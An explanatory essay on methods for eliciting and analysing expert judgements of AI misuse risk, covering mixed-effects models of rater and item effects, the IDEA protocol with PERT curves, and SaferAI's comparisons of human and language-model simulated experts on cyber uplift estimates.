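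The CESG list omits some things that matter for AI misuse. Its questions refer only to "an attacker", but a model may help a novice a great deal and a specialist very little, so each item on AI misuse has to state the attacker's skill and resources. The list also has no question about how easily an attacker could get round a model's safeguards or how much harm a successful attack would do.

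## How mixed-effects models separate raters from items

A rating of 70 may mean that a scenario is dangerous, or only that the expert rates most things high. To distinguish the two, an analyst needs the same expert's ratings of several items and several experts' ratings of the same item. A mixed-effects model is a regression that uses both comparisons at once. It estimates general effects, such as how much public tools ease an attack, and how much of the variation in ratings comes from raters and from items.

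### Three raters and three scenarios

Suppose that three new raters, A, B and C, judge how much an AI system would help attackers in three scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their intervals have these invented midpoints:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 65 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 95 | 75 |
| Scenario's average | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

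The grand mean, the average of all nine midpoints, is 60. A rater effect is the rater's average minus the grand mean, so it is 0 for A, 45 − 60 = −15 for B and 75 − 60 = +15 for C. An item effect is the scenario's average minus the grand mean, which gives −20, 0 and +20.

Adding these effects to the grand mean gives the rating to expect from someone who differs from colleagues only by rating everything higher or lower. For B and scenario 1:

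60 − 15 − 20 = 25

B's midpoint was 20, so −5 is left over. B's other leftovers are +5 and 0, C's are +5, −5 and 0, and A's are all 0.

B and C are 40 points apart on scenario 1. The difference between their rater effects accounts for 30 of those points, and only 10 are specific to the scenario. If B and C discussed only the details of scenario 1, they would probably miss most of their disagreement.

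None of this shows whether C simply likes high numbers or has noticed that the system helps attackers more than A and B believe. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats average differences between participants as ambiguous in the same way, because they could reflect real judgements or just how people use a scale. An analyst who subtracts 15 from each of C's midpoints is assuming that the panel's average is correct.

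The table also shows how much of the variation comes from each source. Variance is the usual measure, roughly the average squared distance from the mean. The nine squared leftovers add up to 100. Only four leftovers can vary freely, because each row and each column must sum to zero, so the leftover variance is 100 / 4 = 25. The three raters' averages have a variance of 225, but each average contains a third of the leftover variance, which the analyst subtracts. The same goes for the scenarios' averages, whose variance is 400:

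rater variance = 225 − 25/3 ≈ 217

item variance = 400 − 25/3 ≈ 392

The total is about 633, of which scenarios account for 62%, raters for 34% and leftovers for 4%.

Whether the raters' 34% share of the variance matters depends on the decision. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, distinguish consistency from agreement. Consistency ignores rater effects, and here it is 392 / (392 + 25) ≈ 0.94, since all three raters put the scenarios in the same order with similar gaps. Agreement counts rater effects as error and is only 392 / 633 ≈ 0.62. A developer deciding which scenario to work on first needs consistency, but a developer comparing ratings with a capability threshold needs agreement, because the threshold is an absolute level. Averaging the three raters' ratings would raise agreement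 to about 0.83.

Three raters are enough to illustrate the calculation but far too few to estimate the variance between raters reliably. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated data in which three AI models grade language learners' answers. The estimated variance between graders was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. According to *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, variance estimates can be very imprecise with fewer than five groups.

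### The regression

The same breakdown, with room for predictors, is:

rating = intercept + fixed effects + rater intercept + item intercept + error

The intercept, 60 in the example, is the expected rating when a typical rater judges a typical item and every predictor is at its reference value. Fixed effects are the contributions of measured variables, such as the number of public tools for an attack, and the regression assumes these contributions are the same for everyone. The example has no fixed effects. The rater and item intercepts correspond to the rater and item effects from the table. The error is whatever remains, such as B's −5.

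A mixed-effects model treats the rater intercepts as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width, rather than estimating a separate, unrelated number for each rater. It treats the item intercepts the same way. Statisticians call these random intercepts. They suit a panel because the analyst usually cares more about what similar experts would say than about A, B and C themselves.

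Random intercepts are also less extreme than the raw effects. A rater whose average is far above everyone else's probably does rate high, but some of the gap is likely to be luck in the particular ratings, so the best estimate lies closer to zero. When everyone has rated the same n items, the estimate is:

raw effect × (n × rater variance) / (n × rater variance + leftover variance)

For C this gives 15 × 650 / 675 ≈ 14.4, so luck hardly affects the estimate. But if the leftovers had a variance of 400 (typically about 20 points each way), C's +15 would shrink to 9.3. With that variance and the same average over 12 scenarios, it would shrink only to 13. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* explains this as partial pooling, in which estimates for raters with few observations also use information from the other raters.

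Nothing in the regression requires the rating to be a midpoint. Suppose the intervals in the example had these widths:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 25 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Scenario's average | 25 | 35 | 15 | 25 |

The grand mean is 25 and the rater effects are 0, +15 and −15. B gives low ratings with wide intervals, while C gives high ratings with narrow ones. B's narrowest interval is wider than C's widest, so a reader comparing raw widths would conclude that B is always less sure than C. The item effects (0, +10 and −10) show that all three raters are least sure about scenario 2. They are surest about scenario 3, although ratings near 100 also leave less room for a wide interval.

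### What predicted the CESG experts' ratings

Ellerby and colleagues fitted this kind of regression to the ratings from CESG, then the information security arm of GCHQ. They ran one regression on the midpoints of the overall difficulty intervals and another on the widths, for both the 532 ratings of breaking components and the 418 ratings of evading defences.

Each attribute had three predictors: its midpoint, its width, and the product of the two. The seven attributes for breaking therefore gave 21 predictors, and the three for evasion gave 9. Ellerby and colleagues standardised the ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then removed predictors that did not contribute significantly. The table shows the remaining coefficients for the components that an attacker must break.

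| Predictor | Effect on overall difficulty | Effect on uncertainty about it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent difficulty, midpoint | .357 | removed |
| Reported frequency, midpoint | −.223 | −.116 |
| Tool availability, midpoint | −.201 | .131 |
| Going unnoticed, midpoint | .142 | removed |
| Maturity, midpoint | .126 | −.093 |
| Inherent difficulty, width | removed | .406 |
| Going unnoticed, width | removed | .268 |
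| Reported frequency, width | removed | .141 |
| Tool availability, width | removed | .095 |
| Maturity, width | .071 | removed |
| Tool availability, midpoint × width | .077 | removed |
| Maturity, midpoint × width | removed | −.122 |
| Going unnoticed, midpoint × width | removed | −.080 |

With everything else equal, a component whose inherent difficulty was one standard deviation higher had an overall difficulty .357 standard deviations higher. Attacks seemed easier if they appear often in public reports or if tools for them are easy to get. Complexity and interaction with data dropped out of both regressions, although GCHQ specialists had thought them worth asking about.

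Uncertainty about individual factors mostly carried over to the overall rating. Experts who were unsure of an attack's inherent difficulty were also unsure of its overall difficulty (.406). For evasion, uncertainty about how much public information would help the attacker had the largest effect on overall uncertainty (.440). Experts were more certain about attacks that public reports describe often.

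The more surprising claim is that uncertainty changes the difficulty rating itself. Experts rated a technology as harder to attack when they were unsure how mature it was, with a coefficient of .071, a fifth of the effect of inherent difficulty. If overall ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the effect of this uncertainty would be about a point and a half. Experts also rated a defence as harder to evade when they were unsure what information was available.

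The product terms show whether an attribute affects difficulty more when experts are sure of it. For tool availability, the effect on difficulty is −.201 + .077 × width, where width is measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect is −.278 when the interval is one standard deviation narrower than average and −.124 when it is one standard deviation wider. An expert who is sure that tools exist treats that as a stronger reason to call an attack easy, which seems sensible. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the large coefficients because of how Ellerby and colleagues chose their predictors.

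### Choosing predictors after seeing the data

Ellerby and colleagues started with every predictor and removed non-significant ones one at a time. At each step they took the one whose t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) was closest to zero and compared the regressions with and without it. If keeping it brought no significant benefit, they preferred whichever version had the lower score on a criterion that penalises extra predictors. They stopped when all the remaining predictors were significant.

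Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst chose the predictors beforehand. If none of the 21 predictors had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.66. A crude correction is to divide 5% by 21 and require p-values below about .0024. All five midpoint effects on difficulty pass easily, but uncertainty about maturity (p = .009) and the product for tool availability (p = .031) fail. In the regression on widths, the effects of uncertainty about inherent difficulty and about going unnoticed also pass.

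Sample splitting is perhaps the easiest proper remedy, according to *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025). An analyst could choose predictors using 19 of the CESG experts and test them on the other 19. Both halves would have rated the same 14 components, though, so an effect peculiar to those components could appear in both. *Selective Inference for Additive and Linear Mixed Models* (2020) offers an alternative that uses all the data together and corrects the p-values for the selection, provided that the analyst can write down the selection rule and rerun it on new data. Removing predictors stepwise by a fixed rule meets this condition. For a new panel on AI misuse, naming a few predictors in advance would be simpler still.

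### Habits that look like findings

Because the same expert supplied both the predictors and the outcome, interval widths can be correlated across experts even when they are unrelated within each expert's ratings. Suppose B's intervals are about 40 wide on every question and C's are about 10 wide, with random variation. Knowing that B was unusually unsure about one component's inherent difficulty would then not help predict B's uncertainty about its overall difficulty. But across the two experts, wide intervals for inherent difficulty go with wide intervals for overall difficulty, because B draws wider intervals than C on both questions.

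A random intercept for each expert doesn't fully solve this. B's wide overall intervals fit equally well with a high intercept for B and with B's wide attribute intervals, so the coefficient may pick up some of the habit. The remedy is to centre within raters, which means subtracting each expert's average from that expert's predictors:

overall width = intercept + β₁ × (attribute width − expert's average attribute width) + β₂ × expert's average attribute width + expert intercept + item intercept + error

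β₁ shows whether an expert who is less sure than usual about an attribute is also less sure than usual overall. β₂ captures habitual differences between experts. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* presents this form of the model, without the item intercept, alongside the alternatives.

The two coefficients can have opposite signs. *To center or not to center?* gives the example of typing. People make more mistakes when they type faster than they usually do, but people who type fast on average tend to be more experienced and make fewer.

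Ellerby and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so their .406 may partly reflect some experts' habit of drawing wide intervals for everything. Habit is unlikely to explain all of it, because the attributes differed in how their widths predicted overall uncertainty. If habit were the only cause, uncertainty about maturity should have predicted overall uncertainty much as uncertainty about inherent difficulty did, but the width for maturity dropped out of the regression except as part of a product term. A reanalysis with centred widths would take little work and would settle the question better than this argument can.

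An expert who was tired or distracted while rating a particular component might draw all eight intervals wide for that component alone, and centring would not correct for this. To check for it, an analyst could predict one expert's overall width from the other experts' average attribute widths for the same component.

### Effects that differ between experts

The regressions also assume that each attribute matters equally to all experts. Whether a tool exists may matter a great deal to a penetration tester but hardly at all to a vulnerability researcher who writes tools. A random slope lets an attribute's coefficient vary from expert to expert, just as a random intercept lets the starting level vary.

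Leaving out random slopes can make an average effect look more certain than it is, and the product terms used to test interactions are vulnerable to this. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* simulated experiments with no three-way interaction and counted how often a test at the 5% level found one anyway. With random intercepts only, the rate was 6.9% with four replications and 19.7% with sixteen; a full set of random slopes reduced these rates to 4.6% and 6.2%. The simulated factors had two levels each, unlike the CESG ratings, so the exact rates don't apply here. But Ellerby and colleagues tested their product terms with random intercepts only, which is another reason not to rely on the smaller ones.

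*How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* warns that regressions with every possible slope can miss real effects, or fail to reach a solution when the data contain too little information. For the CESG experts, an intercept and 21 slopes that may all correlate with one another would require estimating 22 × 23 / 2 = 253 variances and covariances from 532 ratings. A reasonable compromise would be to add slopes only for the effects that matter to the conclusion, and to assume at first that they are uncorrelated. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014) describes widely used software that allows this.

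### How much came from experts and how much from components

Ellerby and colleagues report how much variation remained between experts, between components and in the error after accounting for the predictors. They don't say whether these figures are variances or standard deviations, which matters because only variances add up to a total.

The figures are almost certainly standard deviations. Ellerby and colleagues used the fitlme function in MATLAB, and MathWorks' *covarianceParameters* documentation shows that the software's table of random effects lists standard deviations. The reported standard error of the intercept provides a check. For the difficulty of breaking components it should be roughly:

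√(.183²/38 + .204²/14 + .502²/532) ≈ .066

That is exactly the reported value. Treating the same figures as variances would give .143. The check also works for evasion, where it gives .132 against a reported .133. This reading remains an inference from the reported fit, but squaring the figures then gives each source's share of the remaining variance:

| Outcome | Experts | Components | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
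| Difficulty of breaking | .183 (10%) | .204 (13%) | .502 (77%) |
| Uncertainty about breaking | .127 (4%) | .000 (0%) | .609 (96%) |
| Difficulty of evading | .457 (23%) | .340 (13%) | .772 (65%) |
| Uncertainty about evading | .070 (1%) | .159 (6%) | .643 (93%) |

For the difficulty of breaking, the three remaining variances add up to about .33. If standardising gave the overall ratings a variance of 1, the predictors had already accounted for about two thirds of it. That two thirds probably includes much of the difference between easy and hard components, because components differ in inherent difficulty and in the other attributes. The 13% covers only what all experts saw in a component beyond its rated attributes, so it doesn't show that the experts barely agreed about which components were hard. To measure agreement, an analyst should refit the regression without predictors.

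For evasion the variances add up to .92, so by the same reasoning the three attributes explained less than a tenth of the differences in difficulty. The experts' share is also larger, at 23%. An attribute list that works for one kind of attack step may be nearly useless for another, and anyone adapting the list to biological misuse should expect this.

Experts may have differed in how wide they drew their intervals, even though the expert shares for widths are small. An expert who always draws wide intervals will have drawn them for the attributes too, so the regression may have attributed this habit to the attribute predictors. Centring those predictors would show how much of the habit they had absorbed.

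The zero for components means that, once the regression had accounted for the attributes, no component stood out as one about which everyone was unusually sure or unsure. Experts could still be surer about some of the 14 components than others, but the attributes were enough to explain why a component's intervals were wide.

A zero also doesn't prove that there was no such effect. In the example with three raters, the item variance was the variance of the scenarios' averages minus a share of the leftover variance. If the averages differ by less than chance alone would produce, the result is negative, which a real variance can't be. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) follows the usual practice of reporting such estimates as zero. The software that Ellerby and colleagues used estimates variances differently, but its estimates can't go below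 zero either. By a rough calculation, if the true standard deviation between components had been .06, about a tenth of the error, a study of this size would still have reported zero about a quarter of the time.

### What is in the error

The error makes up 77% of the remaining variance in how hard experts think an item is to break, and 96% of the remaining variance in how uncertain they are about it. Some of the error is disagreement between experts about particular items. For example, one expert may know of a weakness in a particular firewall that the others don't, and would rate it as easy to break every time. The rest is momentary noise, such as a slip of the pen or a passing mood. The two can't be separated when each expert rates each item only once, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025) explain in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*.

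If the error is noise, asking more experts and averaging their answers will reduce it. If it is stable disagreement, some experts know something that others don't, and averaging would hide that knowledge, so a developer should ask the experts for their reasons.

Having experts rate some items twice separates noise from stable disagreement. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* used repeated ratings of some images to include a term for each person's particular taste in the analysis. On an AI misuse panel, each expert could rate three or four steps again at the end of the session, or preferably a week later, when they are less likely to remember their first answers. Half the variance of the differences between first and second ratings estimates the noise variance. If that were .10 in the CESG units (an invented figure), the other .15 of the .25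 error variance would be stable disagreement.

Experts can each be consistent over time and still disagree with one another. In the simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, each AI grader gave very similar scores when it graded the same answers again, with a median reliability of .93. But the largest source of error, at 9.5% of all variance, was disagreement among the three graders about which answers were better. Repeating the grading with only one grader would not have revealed that disagreement.

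### When experts rate only their own fields

All 38 CESG experts rated all the components. This is a complete crossed design, which makes it easy to separate differences between raters from differences between items. A panel on AI misuse can seldom use this design because its experts work in different fields, and a virologist may know little about firewalls. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

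Mixed-effects models can use whatever ratings exist, so gaps in the table are not a problem in themselves. In the simulated grading data, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance by more than .001. Larger gaps are also fine if the researcher plans them. Ten Hove and colleagues describe a design in which six assistants each rate 20 of 60 videos, chosen at random, so that every video gets two ratings. Many different pairs of assistants have videos in common, which lets the analyst compare the assistants with one another. In simulations of incomplete designs, ten Hove and colleagues got the best results from the ordinary maximum-likelihood version of the mixed-effects model.

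Missing ratings become a problem when experts rate only the scenarios in their own fields. Suppose only B rates scenario 1, a cyber attack, and only C rates scenario 3, a biological attack. Their midpoints are 20 and 95, a difference of 75. In the complete table, 40 points of this difference came from the scenarios, 30 from the raters and 5 from the leftovers. With only these two ratings, an analyst could attribute the whole difference to the scenarios or to the raters. Adding more experts would not help if nobody rated both scenarios. *Subset connectedness*, part of the documentation for the rating-analysis program Winsteps, describes the same problem with judges and tasks. The program warns users when their data fall into separate groups.

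If virologists and malware analysts rate entirely different scenarios, a mixed-effects model may give no warning that the data can't separate the raters' severity from differences between the scenarios. The model assumes that all the raters come from one population, so with a large panel it will treat the two groups as equally severe on average and attribute the difference in their ratings to the scenarios. That assumption is doubtful for AI risk, since people may have entered a field because they were already worried about it.

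The remedy is to have everyone rate a few shared items, called anchors. Suppose B and C also both rate scenario 2, at 50 and 70. C's rating is 20 points higher, so the analyst subtracts 20 from the gap of 75 and estimates the difference between scenarios 1 and 3 as 55. The complete table gave 40, so one anchor removes more than half of the error. Several anchors would reduce it further, because the leftover variation in individual ratings would tend to cancel out.

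In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) compared ways of linking raters when most examinees get only one rating. Standard errors were smallest when all raters scored the same linking set. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* describes this approach in a test of spoken English, where every rater scored six benchmark tapes in addition to the normal workload.

Good anchors are harder to find for AI misuse than for spoken English, where every examiner can judge a tape. A virologist asked to rate an attack on a firewall may answer 0 to 100, which shows only that the virologist doesn't know. A better anchor would be a step that virologists and security experts both understand, such as persuading a laboratory employee to open a malicious attachment. The question could also supply the main evidence, so that differences in the answers reflect how people use the scale more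 than what they know. Even then, the analyst has to assume that experts are as severe and as cautious about the anchors as they are about their own subject.

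## The case for a best guess with bounds and a stated confidence

A mixed-effects model can correct for an expert who always draws wide intervals, but it can't show how confident that expert is that they contain the true value. Suppose two experts both answer the ransomware question with 40 to 60. The first means there is a 50% chance that the true number is in that range, and the second means a 95% chance. If their beliefs follow a bell curve, their standard deviations are about 15 and about 5, so the first expert is roughly three times as unsure despite giving the same interval.

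SaferAI asks its experts to state this chance, because its risk models multiply many uncertain numbers:

expected yearly harm = number of attacker groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose an expert rates each of five steps at 0.4 to 0.8. Multiplying the lower ends gives about 1%, and multiplying the upper ends gives about 33%. The product can reach 30% only if all five values are near the top of their ranges. A developer would want to know how likely that is, but the ranges alone don't show it. If each range comes with a probability, a Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the answer by drawing a value for every step, multiplying them, repeating this thousands of times and counting how often the product exceeds 30%.

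Analysts can also calculate with ranges that have no ordinary probabilities attached, for example using Dempster–Shafer theory. Murray and colleagues accept in their methodology paper that such approaches represent an expert's ignorance cleanly, but they chose ordinary probabilities, partly because the alternatives can require very heavy computation.

### Four questions, asked twice

SaferAI's questions come from the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a modified Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see each other's answers and may revise their own. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, present it to people working in conservation and natural resource management, where many decisions depend on expert judgement. For each quantity, the expert answers four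 questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the ends first should discourage experts from settling on a favourite number and adding a little on each side. The last question lets them choose their own level of confidence, so they don't have to work out a 90% range. According to Murray and colleagues, the protocol's developers favour this because it reduces systematic errors in stated confidence. It also avoids the ambiguity that the Nottingham researchers found in "How confident are you?", since the confidence refers to a specific range. The protocol has a shorter version for yes-or-no events that omits the confidence question, but SaferAI used all four questions for probabilities too.

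Experts first study the evidence and answer privately, then see the whole group's answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, the group discussed each person's best estimate and range along with the combined result. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people examine their reasoning, not to produce a consensus. Experts then answer again in private, and the researchers combine the second answers mathematically.

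### When the best guess is off-centre

Suppose an expert estimates how many attacks a group would attempt in a year with AI help. The lowest plausible number is 10, the highest is 90 and the best guess is 20. The midpoint is (10 + 90) / 2 = 50, two and a half times the best guess.

For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, a smooth curve between a lowest value a and a highest value b that peaks at the most likely value m. Its mean is:

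(a + 4m + b) / 6 = (10 + 80 + 90) / 6 = 30

This curve gives only a 9% chance that the number is above 50. The formula for yearly harm multiplies the number of attempts by all the other factors, so an analyst who used the midpoint would overstate the expected harm by two thirds, and one who used the best guess of 20 would understate it by a third. Experts B and C gave the same range of 20 to 100, but their best guesses of 60 and 35 result in PERT means of 60 and about 43.

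The example simplifies by treating 10 and 90 as limits that the true number cannot pass. An expert who is 80% confident in the range thinks there is a 20% chance that the number lies outside it. SaferAI's software therefore fits a and b so that the curve matches the stated confidence, instead of setting them to the expert's bounds. If the 20% splits evenly between the two sides, the fitted curve runs from about 0 to about 193, and its mean is about 45. That mean is about 50% higher than before, although the expert's bounds and best guess haven't changed. An analyst who asks for a best guess and bounds but not a confidence level could therefore be badly wrong about the mean.

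The result still depends partly on the analyst's choices. The weight of 4 on the best guess is a convention, and another curve through the same points would have a different mean. For probabilities, SaferAI fits a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction. It has only two adjustable parameters, but the expert has supplied three values, a peak and two bounds, so the fit is usually approximate.

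SaferAI asks experts for the most likely value and derives the mean from the fitted curve. It doesn't ask for the mean directly because, in research that Murray and colleagues cite, experts tended to report the value they thought most likely, whichever average the researcher wanted.

### Testing the cycle in a two-hour workshop

SaferAI first tried the protocol on a single step of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an online workshop about a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company. Experts estimated the chance that the group would successfully create and deploy its malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% if the group did not use AI.

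The experts had to estimate risk from results on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. The researchers picked five exercises with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, experts assumed it was the hardest exercise the group's AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

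Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered for all five exercises. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The remaining answers suggested that the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Much of that last range came from a split between the two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought that developing real malware is much messier than solving an exercise, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. On the fourth exercise, the first group's final answers ranged from 55% to 60%, while both answers from the second group were 33%.

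The discussions had probably widened the split. On that exercise, one member of the first group went from 40% before the discussion to 55% after it, while one member of the second went from 35% to 33%. Neither had received new data about the model, only their own group's arguments. Close agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that experts know the answer. But one expert revised an answer for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%, so a second round may also catch misunderstandings.

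The published answers are single percentages, so they don't show whether the second group would have ruled out the first group's 60%. The experts also asked how well defended the company was, how skilled the criminals were at using AI and how long they had. Leaving such questions unanswered can change an estimate as much as a difference of opinion about AI.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

For the ransomware model, SaferAI used all four questions. It approached 43 cyber-security experts, and nine took part. They estimated ten factors, including the number of groups, the attempts per group, the damage and the chance of success at various steps. They estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability, so the first round involved 50 estimates, made up of 200 numbers and 50 written explanations. Experts worked in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and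 then answered again.

Each capability level was again defined by the hardest task the model could solve more than nine times in ten. This time the tasks came from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts also had to infer what else such a model could do, since an attacker seldom needs to solve the exact task that defines the level.

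SaferAI fitted a curve to every answer, then ran a simulation thousands of times. In each run, the computer picked one of the nine experts at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values to get a figure for yearly harm. Together, the runs gave a distribution for the whole panel.

Each expert's answers are kept together because they are correlated. Someone who thinks AI helps attackers at one step often thinks so at the others. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 0.4 chance of success, another gives each 0.8, and both are certain of their numbers. In runs that use one expert at a time, the whole attack has a 1% chance of success half the time and a 33% chance the other half, for an average of 17%. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each step, the average would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the attack would have a 33% chance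 of success in only one run in 32. Mixing the experts would cut the expected risk by about half and make the 33% result look rare, although one of the two experts is certain of it.

However, the method doesn't capture correlations between one expert's doubts about different steps. For Expert C, who thought the model would either usually fail or work nearly every time, high values at different steps should occur together. SaferAI draws each step's value independently, so its simulation would underestimate how often C's worst case occurs. Asking experts how their doubts about different steps are connected could correct this, but it would add even more questions.

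### Where the experts differed most

The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities. Their differences about quantities also grew as the assumed model became more capable, while those about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If the chance of a step is already 60%, no expert can say that AI will triple it, but one can say that AI will triple the number of attackers and another that AI will multiply that number by twenty. Murray and colleagues also think the experts were truly unsure what success on advanced benchmark tasks would mean for real attacks.

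The best guesses and bounds affected the total. Human estimates of yearly harm became more heavy-tailed as capability rose. With AI help, the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, so a developer who saw only that range would not have seen the expected harm.

A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five capability levels of one factor. With only nine experts, a couple of mistakes like these can noticeably change the result, and neither a range nor a stated confidence corrects them. A facilitator who checks each answer against the baseline would probably catch both.

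### Language models as simulated experts

Nine human experts covered only one of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios. For the others, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. The model had to analyse the benchmark task, give a first estimate, consider whether it was over- or underconfident, and then give a final answer and range. SaferAI used a single round because a second had made no significant difference in early trials.

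The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison:

| | Simulated experts compared with the nine humans |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Total harm | Much smaller increases, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread within the group | Smaller |
| Use of wide ranges | Less consistent about giving them to estimates far from the group's average |
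| Harder benchmark tasks | Sometimes less uplift than for easier tasks |

The gap in total harm is a reason not to judge simulated experts by the probabilities alone. The close agreement on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks, because both kinds of expert had the same baseline figures and probabilities cannot exceed 100%.

The ranges also caused a problem. In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against a large firm, the calculated harm was lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts had argued that the tools of the time would create friction and could mislead skilled attackers, but they had also given much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ones. In an invented example, the baseline range is 10 to 90 with a best guess of 20, which gives a PERT mean of 30. A simulated expert raises the best guess to 22 but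 gives a range of 15 to 29, which has a mean of 22. The calculated risk falls by more than a quarter, even though the expert thinks AI helps the attacker.

One cyber-security expert reviewed all the simulated values for implausible answers. A separate test provides a little evidence that such reviews work. SaferAI sent a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But a reviewer may be much better at spotting a wrong number than at spotting a range that is too narrow.

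### The 2026 follow-up

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated both of SaferAI's studies with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the ransomware study, so the work isn't fully independent. Each panel had five invented specialists, and another language model summarised their arguments between rounds.

For the workshop question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from the more worried human group's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human group. In the ransomware study, both models were again close to the humans on probabilities but less close on the numbers of attackers and attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift than the human experts at high capability levels, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had predicted less. The error on quantities evidently depends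 on the model, so an analyst can't fix it by scaling up every simulated estimate.

Lorenz and Fritz also checked the models against known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. The panellists' plausible ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

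Those percentages also show why the fourth question, which asks for a stated confidence, is useful. Lorenz and Fritz describe asking for an estimate, a plausible range and a reason, but not a confidence. A success rate of 39% would be a clear failure for a panellist that had claimed 90% confidence, but nearly perfect for one that had claimed 40%. If a range has no probability attached, it can turn out to be unhelpful, but nobody can say exactly how wrong it was.

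The summaries between rounds made the spread less informative. Estimates from different simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the experts read the summary, although they received no new evidence. Estimates from the same simulated expert running on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and still differed by 4.4 after the summary. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round spread and disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty. An analyst might reasonably use simulated experts for extra best guesses on probabilities, but shouldn't treat the width of their ranges as a substitute for human experts' uncertainty.

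One disagreement with the humans came from the wording of the question. The information sheet for the ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the payment from a victim who pays, but four of the five specialists in each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. The written reasons revealed the misreading. A group that shares a misreading can give narrow ranges that agree with each other but answer a different question.

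### Is it worth the time?

The obvious objection to all this is that it is expensive and slow. SaferAI's 2026 forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* puts the human study of one scenario at $10,000 and eight weeks. Each expert may have to work part-time for up to a month, and few people know both AI and cyber security well enough to take part. By the time they finish, a new AI model may have made some of their assumptions obsolete.

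SaferAI reduces the work by leaving out any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, since AI can't raise that rate much further. Its main way of reducing the work, though, is to use simulated experts for the remaining steps. Murray and colleagues argue that language models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because their speed and low price would allow far more estimates. The models can also repeat a study whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to repeat an older study of melting ice sheets, and adding newer observations lowered its median estimates of sea-level rise by 11% to 28%. The weak results on quantities make this approach only partly convincing for now.

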